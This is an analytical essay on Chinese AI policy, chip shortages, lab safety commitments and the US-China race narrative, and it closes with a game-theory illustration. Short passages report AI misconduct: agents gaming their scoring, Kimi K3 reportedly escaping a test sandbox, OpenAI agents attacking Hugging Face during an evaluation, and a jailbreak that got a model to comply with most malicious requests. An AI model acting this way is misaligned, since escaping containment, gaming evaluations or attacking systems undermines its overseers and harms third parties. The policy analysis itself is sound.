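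Not all state experts think loss of control is an urgent risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could bring loss of control but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Others are preparing anyway. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a research academy under the industry ministry added deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark.

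### What the laboratories do

Chinese companies have promised more than the law requires. Zhipu joined the international pledge in May 2024. That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to make teams responsible for safety, test their models by attacking them and be more open about the results. The commitments set no threshold at which a company must stop.

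The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025, is the clearest Chinese text on when a laboratory should stop training. It sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model and monitor it, while a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and trains models itself, but the framework is voluntary.

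When the laboratory applied the scheme to recent Chinese and American models that summer, it found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for help with biological and chemical weapons. None had reached yellow for cyberattack, but that finding was soon out of date. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

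*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill and let vetted security partners examine it during the two-week delay. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' strongest models for cybersecurity work, and can later withdraw access. Z.ai can't withdraw a model from people who have downloaded its weights, and two weeks is a short time to find all its flaws. Still, Z.ai delayed the release because of what the model could do, even though it faced strong commercial competition and none of the binding rules required a delay.

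Other disclosures in 2026 were narrower. Concordia AI's October newsletters describe how DeepSeek tries to stop agents from exploiting flaws in their scoring instead of doing the task, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi. The curbs matter because, according to Reuters, researchers had said in August that Kimi K3 got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not reply to Reuters' questions about it.

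Outside assessments mostly put Chinese laboratories behind the best American ones on safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, graded eight companies on a scale where 4 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.67, then OpenAI with 2.31 and Google DeepMind with 2.08. Z.ai got 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. But xAI and Meta scored about the same, with 1.17 and 1.10, so nationality explains only part of the gap. Companies also get credit in the index for publishing what they do, so a laboratory that tested carefully in private would score badly.

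Direct tests avoid that problem. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model using a common trick for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The testers work for a government that competes with DeepSeek, and the model is now old. But the state-affiliated Chinese think tank also found that most coding models were poorly protected against use in cyberattacks.

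Concordia AI, which regularly tests leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The companies had therefore made the most progress on preventing harmful answers, which their regulators test for, and the least on preventing loss of control, the risk that would justify a pause.

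### Whether Beijing could order a halt

Beijing can already keep a chatbot off the market, so it might also be able to stop frontier development quickly. Only a few Chinese companies can train frontier models, and officials could summon all of their chief executives in a day. The companies need the regulator's goodwill for every product they launch, so refusing would put future launches at risk. Lian Jye Su of Omdia thinks Beijing's central authority over infrastructure and business may make it better able than Washington to respond to an AI disaster.

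Beijing did something similar with video games when it stopped licensing new ones in July 2021 and did not resume until April 2022. Studios could still develop games during the freeze, as Baidu could still train models in 2023, but the studios earned less and some cut staff. A freeze on new AI services would probably slow training indirectly too, by reducing the income that pays for it. It would have less effect on companies that rely on investors' money or customers abroad.

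The other argument is that rules which take effect at public release don't restrain what a laboratory does before then. This is a serious weakness if the danger is loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, and TC260 itself cites that kind of case. A Chinese laboratory that had the same accident might have broken computer-crime laws, but the generative-AI measures would not yet have required it to file anything. Self-improvement widens the gap, because a company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. SCMP's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) describes Chinese developers pursuing self-improving systems.

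The first argument is about what Beijing could do and the second is about current law, so both can be right. Officials could probably halt development without a statute, through a private instruction from the Party leadership, but they lack a way to know whether companies had obeyed. The documents companies file describe finished services. Officials can tell from a data centre's electricity bill that its chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or serving an old one. Wang doubts that either government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

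Chinese regulators could fix much of this by requiring laboratories to report large training runs before they start and admit inspectors during them. Reuters notes that Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies and that China has not. A reporting duty would place little burden on the laboratories and would not commit Beijing to a pause. It would also give Chinese negotiators evidence to show the Americans, who are unlikely to accept a private instruction as proof that training has stopped.

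## Whether China holds back by choice or for lack of chips

A Chinese rule against very large training runs would have little effect today, because few Chinese companies have enough chips for one. The shortage also makes it hard to tell whether China is choosing not to build the most capable models or is unable to.

### Weakness that looks like restraint

The chip shortage can also explain most of the evidence for the other readings. A country that can't reach the frontier loses nothing by talking about limits on it, and gains if the talk slows the leader. If its chips are few and scattered, it will naturally use them in factories and hospitals, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips wired together. If the shortage is the real reason, AI Plus and Xi's warnings about loss of control would both fade once China could get the chips. The Soviet Union set a precedent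 in June 1946, when it proposed an international ban on atomic weapons while only the United States had any. The Soviets were building their own bomb at the time and tested one three years later.

The believer in ChinaTalk's debate said, "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters." *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes a similar assumption. It warns that three million H200s, a powerful but no longer top-of-the-range chip from the American company Nvidia, could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres and help its laboratories close the gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that American export controls are primarily about the pursuit of advanced AI, which needs ever more computing power, and only secondarily about chips.

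If a shortage of chips is holding China back, some of the best evidence that Beijing favors adoption over the frontier becomes much weaker. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke treated the lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI as a sign of Beijing's priorities, but it could equally be a sign that Beijing lacked the chips for one.

The timing weakens the objection, however. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that Beijing was already favouring facial recognition, driverless cars and factory automation before the American controls began in 2022, when most Chinese companies could still buy the best chips. This is only moderately strong evidence, because few governments anywhere were thinking about very large models in those years. If the objection were right, and calling for a pause had no downside and might slow the Americans, Chinese diplomats should also be doing it constantly. Yet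 even MIRI's collection of encouraging statements has no official endorsing a pause.

### How large the shortage is

China clearly has a shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

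Other estimates of China's share differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, about a third of China's compute. The number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of measurement.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to around 9 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets 11 per cent from Epoch AI's ownership data by measuring electrical power instead, presumably because Chinese chips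 use more electricity for the same work.

These figures exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules have generally allowed, as Epoch AI notes. Renting abroad is becoming more restricted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China.

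China can't make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so Huawei's output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip needs a constant supply of data, and the best ones get it from high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it in quantity. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. About half of this year's chips use a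 slower kind of memory, which is better suited to the first stage of answering a user's question than to training.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States. Huawei is now pooling chips there, though on a small scale by American standards. In early 2025 ChinaTalk's sceptic could still argue that China had added over a million chips in a year and merely failed to pool them.

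Chinese AI companies are also short of money, though this is harder to measure. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that restates Stanford's figures, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Such figures usually leave out what large companies spend from their own income, but American companies spend more there too. In 2024 Microsoft spent $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion, each at least three times what Alibaba plans to spend in an average year. Chinese companies also have less revenue. Epoch AI finds that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

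But the biggest Chinese companies could pay for more chips than they get. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### What Chinese developers say

The frankest account comes from Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, in a four-hour talk to investors that leaked in July 2026. OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the talk to 20 May and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. The leak seems to have hurt the company, as *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it suspended its second funding round.

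In the excerpts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He says it can't train a model as large as the largest ones, which he estimates use about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text they process. Chinese models use tens of billions. He says that training one of the largest size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. He sees almost no gap in talent.

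Liang was asking investors for money, so he had a reason to say that money and chips were all he lacked. Still, his complaint fits the outside estimates. He also said he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price and ideally spend the new money within six months, which suggests he is not holding back by choice. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour discussion.

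Liang was more optimistic about Chinese hardware than most foreign analysts. He thought the problem was how many chips Huawei could make, and expected people to accept within a year that its software works. Epoch AI's older *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes that software as unstable and badly documented, so developers can train on Chinese chips only at extra cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, China's shortage is already more about the number of chips than about whether they can train large models.

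### The gap between the models

Chinese laboratories have roughly a tenth of the world's compute but are closer to the frontier than that share might suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Liang's estimates of the gap were longer and inconsistent. In a single answer he said China was 12 to 18 months behind, then six to 12 months, and then, "simply put", two years behind with a twentieth of the computing power.

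The first two estimates measure something narrower than the gap between countries. Epoch AI's estimate compares models with public weights to models without them, so it would change if Alibaba stopped publishing its best model or an American company started publishing its own. The British estimate covers a single skill, and a laboratory might do well at it because it trains heavily on code.

Estimates of how far China trails the frontier are weak evidence of what Beijing wants. A laboratory trying its hardest with few chips could be six months behind, and so could one with plenty of chips and little interest in being first, so inferring effort from the gap requires knowing the resources too. China's resources are small, so a small gap suggests that its companies are trying very hard.

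Distillation complicates even that inference, because it gives a laboratory some of the benefit of American computing power without the chips. If a Chinese laboratory needs four months to learn from each new American model, it will stay about four months behind whether the Americans improve quickly or slowly, and whether the Chinese government is pursuing AGI or only wants better software for factories. Copied answers may also raise scores on familiar tests more than they raise ability on new problems, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

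### When Beijing had a choice

At least twice since the middle of 2025, Beijing could have had more chips, and both times it turned most of them away. Those decisions are better evidence of whether China holds back by choice or for lack of chips.

The first case was the H20, a weaker chip that Washington blocked and then allowed again in 2025. Beijing effectively stopped those sales around August, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The second case was the H200, which performs about six times better than the H20. Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025. His officials then set conditions, including a 25 per cent tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on exports to China at half the number of chips shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia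 stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Effectively halts purchases |
| January 2026 | Clears the H200 case by case | Tells customs agents that it can't enter, and companies to buy it only if necessary |
| May 2026 | Has approved about ten Chinese buyers | Still withholds permission |
| July 2026 | Calls H200 exports "minimal" | Reportedly offers limited permission, for training |
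| November 2026 | Issues new export rules; Nvidia stops shipping | Keeps about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |

The word "minimal" came from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs American export controls. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them to China and gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that new American export rules had appeared the day before and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had pushed for the sales, had just left. Nvidia's new chair spoke of "national security dynamics", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Since then, Beijing's reluctance alone cannot explain China's lack of H200s.

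Before then, a lack of chips explained most of why China held back. The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the $27,000 apiece reported in January, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's sales. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted many of them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

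If that figure is even roughly right, Beijing was keeping out a great deal of computing power. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong equalled more than two-thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. Liang says he needs 200,000 Huawei chips, which equal about 100,000 H100s if, as Epoch AI estimates, an Ascend 950 does half the work of an H100. The chips in Hong Kong would have been enough for six such clusters, though someone would still have had to build the data centres and find the electricity.

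The refusal was expensive for Chinese companies. CNA reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. The supply of chips is a constraint, but in 2026 Beijing created part of that constraint itself. The simplest version of the objection, that China would take any chip it could get, seems right about the companies but is wrong about the government.

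### Indifference or self-sufficiency

Beijing may have held back because it doesn't care much about the frontier and saw no reason to pay an American company for chips it could do without, or because it wants China to make its own. Trump gave the second reason. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*, he said Beijing had turned the chips down by choice, preferring to build up a Chinese alternative. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also said that Beijing wanted to steer investment to companies such as Huawei. Both men had an interest in blaming Beijing for the lack of sales, but IFP, which opposes selling China powerful chips, also expected Beijing to restrict imports of American chips to create demand for domestic ones. The Chinese authorities gave no explanation in January, and some of Reuters' sources thought they might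 be seeking leverage in trade talks.

The details of the restrictions suggest that the aim is self-sufficiency. In January, officials were considering a quota that would require H200 buyers to buy a share of domestic chips too, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). They also left undefined when a purchase was "necessary", which allowed them to relax the rule if Chinese models fell too far behind. By July they were reportedly willing to let companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek buy limited numbers for training, but wanted them to run their finished models on Chinese processors. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, and Beijing would have had little reason to make an exception for it if it had been indifferent to the frontier.

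The same exception counts against the view that China is holding back out of caution. A government that feared the training of more capable models would probably not make training the one purpose for which companies could import better chips. None of these reports mentions loss of control as a reason for keeping the H200 out.

The policy doesn't look like part of a race either. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. Together, 200,000 H200s would be twice what Liang says his giant model needs, but 10,000 is only a tenth of it. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, would probably have pooled the chips and worried about Huawei later. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei won't catch up with Nvidia this decade, so the policy, like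 the pressure on laboratories to use domestic hardware, makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest.

Someone who thinks China wants to reach the frontier could answer that American supply was never reliable enough to plan around. Washington had blocked the H20 before allowing it, and a laboratory that relied on the H200 would have lost its supply within a year of Trump's offer. This is a good reason not to depend on Nvidia, but a weaker reason to leave chips in a warehouse, since a company can use the H200s it has already bought whatever Washington does next. To justify leaving them unused, Beijing would have to believe that each imported chip takes a sale from Huawei, which is doubtful while Huawei can't meet existing demand.

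### If chips became plentiful

If Chinese companies could suddenly get three million H200-class chips, the number CFR considered, they would do larger training runs under all three readings, because founders like Liang want them and could pay for some of them. The government, however, would behave differently under each reading. Chinese chips would make this a clearer test than American ones, which Beijing might again refuse in order to help Huawei. On Epoch AI's forecast, China won't have enough of its own chips until at least the 2030s.

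If China is mainly trying to reach the frontier of AI, we would expect Beijing to help a few laboratories gather chips into clusters as large as the American ones, and to keep funding them even when a new model costs more than its products can earn. We would also expect the laboratories to rely less on distillation and to keep some of their best models closed once they had a lead worth protecting.

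If China's priority is adoption, most of the new chips would go to running models for ordinary users. The price of using AI would fall, and officials would publicize the number of hospitals and factories served. Training would also grow, but only to the extent that it improved products. Chinese laboratories might stay a few months behind even with enough chips to lead, because they could get good software for less money by letting the Americans pay for the expensive experiments.

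The caution reading makes the most surprising prediction, that China would hold back more when it had more to gain from advancing. Once Chinese laboratories could train models that might escape control, officials would start to regulate training itself, requiring laboratories to report large runs and to stop at set thresholds. Beijing would also find a pause on equal terms easier to accept, since stopping would no longer fix China in second place. If talk of keeping AI under human control became less common as the chips arrived, the people who see Chinese restraint as mere weakness would have been right.

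## The risk of reading American motives into China

Chinese laboratories will be short of chips for years, so American officials have to guess what Beijing would do with more of them. The easiest guess is that Beijing would do what American officials would. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that another government shares the analyst's motives.

The American motive for racing comes from what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. People who hold it expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, which would turn even a small lead into one that no rival could overcome. They think the leader could then develop weapons that easily disarm everyone else, and that it would keep control of its own AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*,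 ideas like these became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared, and strengthened the Biden administration's wish to hold China back by restricting its access to chips.

A government that believed all of this would have good reason to race. We know much less about whether China's leaders believe it. Transformer cites a People's Daily article in which China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries competed hard over those technologies too, but no government thought that the first country to develop one would rule the rest.

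### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has argued together with Kristy Loke that China puts adoption first, also wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the best-known attack on the idea that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He concludes that this idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely accept it. They think some of these actors believe their own claims, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

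The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the story to 2017, when the State Council announced its ambitions for 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models said it would let China take the lead. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War".

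Several of these people stood to gain. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Companies that opposed regulation could argue that each new rule would help Beijing. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

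People can profit from saying something true, so none of this shows that the story is false. People have also used the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites the contest with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At most one of them can be right about which policy the contest requires, but perhaps neither is using the contest only as an excuse.

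Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" seems right about a race to superintelligence and world dominance, but too strong about competition in general, since Xi and Gao Wen have both talked about AI in competitive terms. American lobbying is also easier to find, because American companies make their case in Senate hearings and newspaper advertisements, while a Chinese company that wanted the state to pay for a race would probably ask in private.

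In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race to AGI is between American companies, which cite China to justify it. If they are right, a Chinese promise to slow down would remove the companies' favourite argument for racing but not their main reason to hurry, because OpenAI, for example, would still be competing with Anthropic.

### How the story could come true

A false belief that China is racing could still cause a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes this as a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive steps as a threat. American companies and agencies invest more because they expect China to race. Chinese officials see the investment and conclude that America means to dominate them, so they invest more too. The Americans then take the Chinese investment as proof that China is racing.

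Chinese officials have plenty of reasons to doubt that America might slow down. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". When the action plan came out, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how American talk of a race could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to support a slowdown.

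American progress can speed up Chinese laboratories even if no official in Beijing changes his mind. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how it worked, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release which approach would succeed. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. America may therefore speed up China by hurrying, without gaining much of a lead.

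Rendall and colleagues think a race would be dangerous for America even if it seemed likely to win. America might still lose, or the race might provoke a war, since a country that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would be tempted to attack first. Taiwan would worsen a crisis because it makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. They also see a new risk, that both countries would neglect safety and lose control of the AI.

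They don't think China is racing yet, partly because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that came with the nuclear arms race. That evidence is getting weaker now that Beijing has proposed export controls on some AI technologies. It is hard to say how much American talk influenced that proposal. Chinese planners also briefly mentioned AGI in the Five-Year Plan eight months after the American action plan, but DeepSeek's success would explain that just as well.

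### The missile gap

Americans have exaggerated a rival's programme before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviets had about four missiles ready to fire, fewer than the United States had.

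The analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would want that many. But the first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, so Moscow built only a few and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the missiles that America built in response, also encouraged it by giving some of the highest estimates.

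The race then became real, as the United States deployed about 1,000 missiles and the Soviet Union passed that number by around 1970. The Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one, but Soviet leaders had also been forced to back down over Cuba in 1962 and did not want to do so again. For much of the 1960s, American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. The episode is a warning against assuming either that a rival will build everything it can or that it will keep holding back.

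Satellites settled the argument in 1961 because missile launchers are large and have only one use. AI is harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and a data centre has many uses.

### The case for planning on a race

The best-known argument for American leadership does not depend on China already racing. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that if American laboratories did not become much harder to steal from, China would be able to compete once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". Someone who agrees with him can accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh writes about China's present aims.

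The argument is that a prudent government plans for what a rival could do, because intentions can change faster than capabilities. Beijing defended its zero-Covid policy for almost three years, then dropped most of it within weeks in December 2022. It could change its mind about AGI just as quickly, after one impressive model or one frightening intelligence report. If the United States had by then decided not to build the necessary data centres and power stations, it would need years to build them.

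Aschenbrenner also believes that an American lead makes AI safer. He thinks America could spend part of a two-year lead making its systems safe, whereas with a lead of only two months, each side would be afraid to stop and check anything. He would use the lead to get China to accept an agreement against the spread of dangerous AI, once Beijing could see that it was going to lose.

The point about intentions seems right, but it supports less than its advocates claim. Capabilities change slowly in China too. Huawei makes so few chips that even if the Politburo decided tomorrow that AGI was a priority, China would need years to build clusters like America's. That would give Washington some warning. The United States could prepare for a change in Beijing's intentions by keeping its advantage in chips and electricity and watching Chinese construction closely, while still training its own models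 more slowly than it could.

Theft is the main exception, because a stolen model could improve China's position overnight. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would keep out the best-resourced states. The risk of theft is a strong reason to protect the models, which Aschenbrenner also wants. It gives little reason to train new ones faster, since a thief gains more from a better model.

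Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner took for granted that China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that America would then use its lead for safety. A lead helps safety only if whoever holds it is willing to give some of it up, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

### The belief that China is patient and wise

People who reject the race story sometimes replace it with a more flattering one, in which an ancient civilisation has taught China's leaders to take the long view and avoid rash competition. A favourite anecdote for this view rests on a misunderstanding. During President Nixon's 1972 visit, Premier Zhou Enlai was asked about the effects of the French Revolution and replied that it was too early to say. Chas Freeman, a diplomat who interpreted on the visit, later explained that Zhou was talking about the French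 student protests of 1968, which makes his answer a sensible comment on recent events and not a sign that he thought in centuries.

Chinese leaders have often been in a hurry. In 1957 Mao said that China would overtake Britain in steel within 15 years, and he soon shortened the deadline. In the Great Leap Forward that followed, villagers melted down their pots to meet production targets, and tens of millions of people died in a famine. Haste is still common in AI policy, though the consequences are less deadly. Chongqing promised to beat the national adoption targets before anyone had settled what counted as adoption.

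Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory leads humanity into a new era, and that he finds little of this in Chinese writing. He is probably right about most of it, but it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to national character. The founder of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, which is also a heroic story. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explains the difference more practically, saying that spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry but few advanced chips. If those conditions changed, China's approach could change too.

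Supporters of a pause may also read their own concerns into China. An American worried about human extinction may assume Xi shares that worry whenever he mentions loss of control, though Xi may have other risks in mind.

### A worked example

Suppose China and the United States must each choose either to slow down or to race, which here means training the most capable models as fast as they can. The table shows made-up payoffs for three versions of China, with higher numbers better for China.

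| Illustration only: payoff to China | Wants the lead | Fears being left behind | Ignores America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| China races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| China slows alone | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A China that wants the lead does best by racing, whether America races or slows. If America slows, China gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If America races, China gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. When both sides have such payoffs, game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each would race even though both would prefer that neither did.

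A China that fears being left behind differs only in its top two numbers, which have changed places. It thinks that powerful AI is dangerous enough that a joint slowdown is better than winning. But it still prefers racing to being the only one that slows, so its choice depends on what it expects America to do. Let p be the probability, in China's estimate, that America will slow down. If China slows, it gets 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise:

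4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

If China races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise:

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing is better when 1 + 3p > 2 + p, which simplifies to p > 0.5, so China should slow if it thinks America is more likely than not to do the same. At a probability of 0.2, slowing is worth 1.6 and racing 2.2. At 0.8, slowing is worth 3.4 and racing 2.8.

If China ignored America, it would set its pace by domestic needs, such as what its factories can use. Its payoff would be 3 from slowing and 2 from racing, whatever American labs did. If those payoffs were reversed, it would train at full speed, also for domestic reasons, perhaps because it wanted more reliable agents. An American slowdown would make no difference to it in either case.

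Suppose China refuses to slow down, as Americans would say it did in 2026. We would expect a China that wanted the lead to refuse. A China that only feared being left behind would also have refused, because Trump had ruled out an American slowdown and p was therefore far below one half. We can't tell from the refusal alone which motive China had. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* says that both capitals know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. That description also fits either motive, since it leaves out whether Beijing would still race if it were sure that Washington had stopped.

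Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use similar tables to argue against racing. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff when both sides race because of the risk of catastrophe, and lower the payoff for racing alone because a lead might not bring lasting dominance. Each side then gets 3 whether it races or slows, as long as the other slows. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, and slowing is equally good only if a government is certain that its rival will slow too. Their argument thus depends heavily on showing that a country can influence whether its rival races.

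### What each case would mean for Washington

Many American supporters of racing reject that possibility. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* finds that they commonly say China would race regardless of what the United States did. If China wants the lead, they are right that it would race. America would raise China's payoff from 2 to 4 by slowing on its own, and would get nothing in return.

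Even so, a China that wanted the lead could gain from an agreement, because it gets 3 points if both countries slow down and only 2 if both race. The difficulty is that it could gain more by cheating until it is caught. Suppose the game repeats every few months and America starts racing again as soon as it discovers that China has cheated. Compared with complying, China then gains one point per round until America finds out and loses one per round afterwards. Quick inspections would leave China worse off for cheating, unless it could win outright before anyone noticed. So even the most suspicious Americans have reason to want an agreement, provided it includes inspections and penalties.

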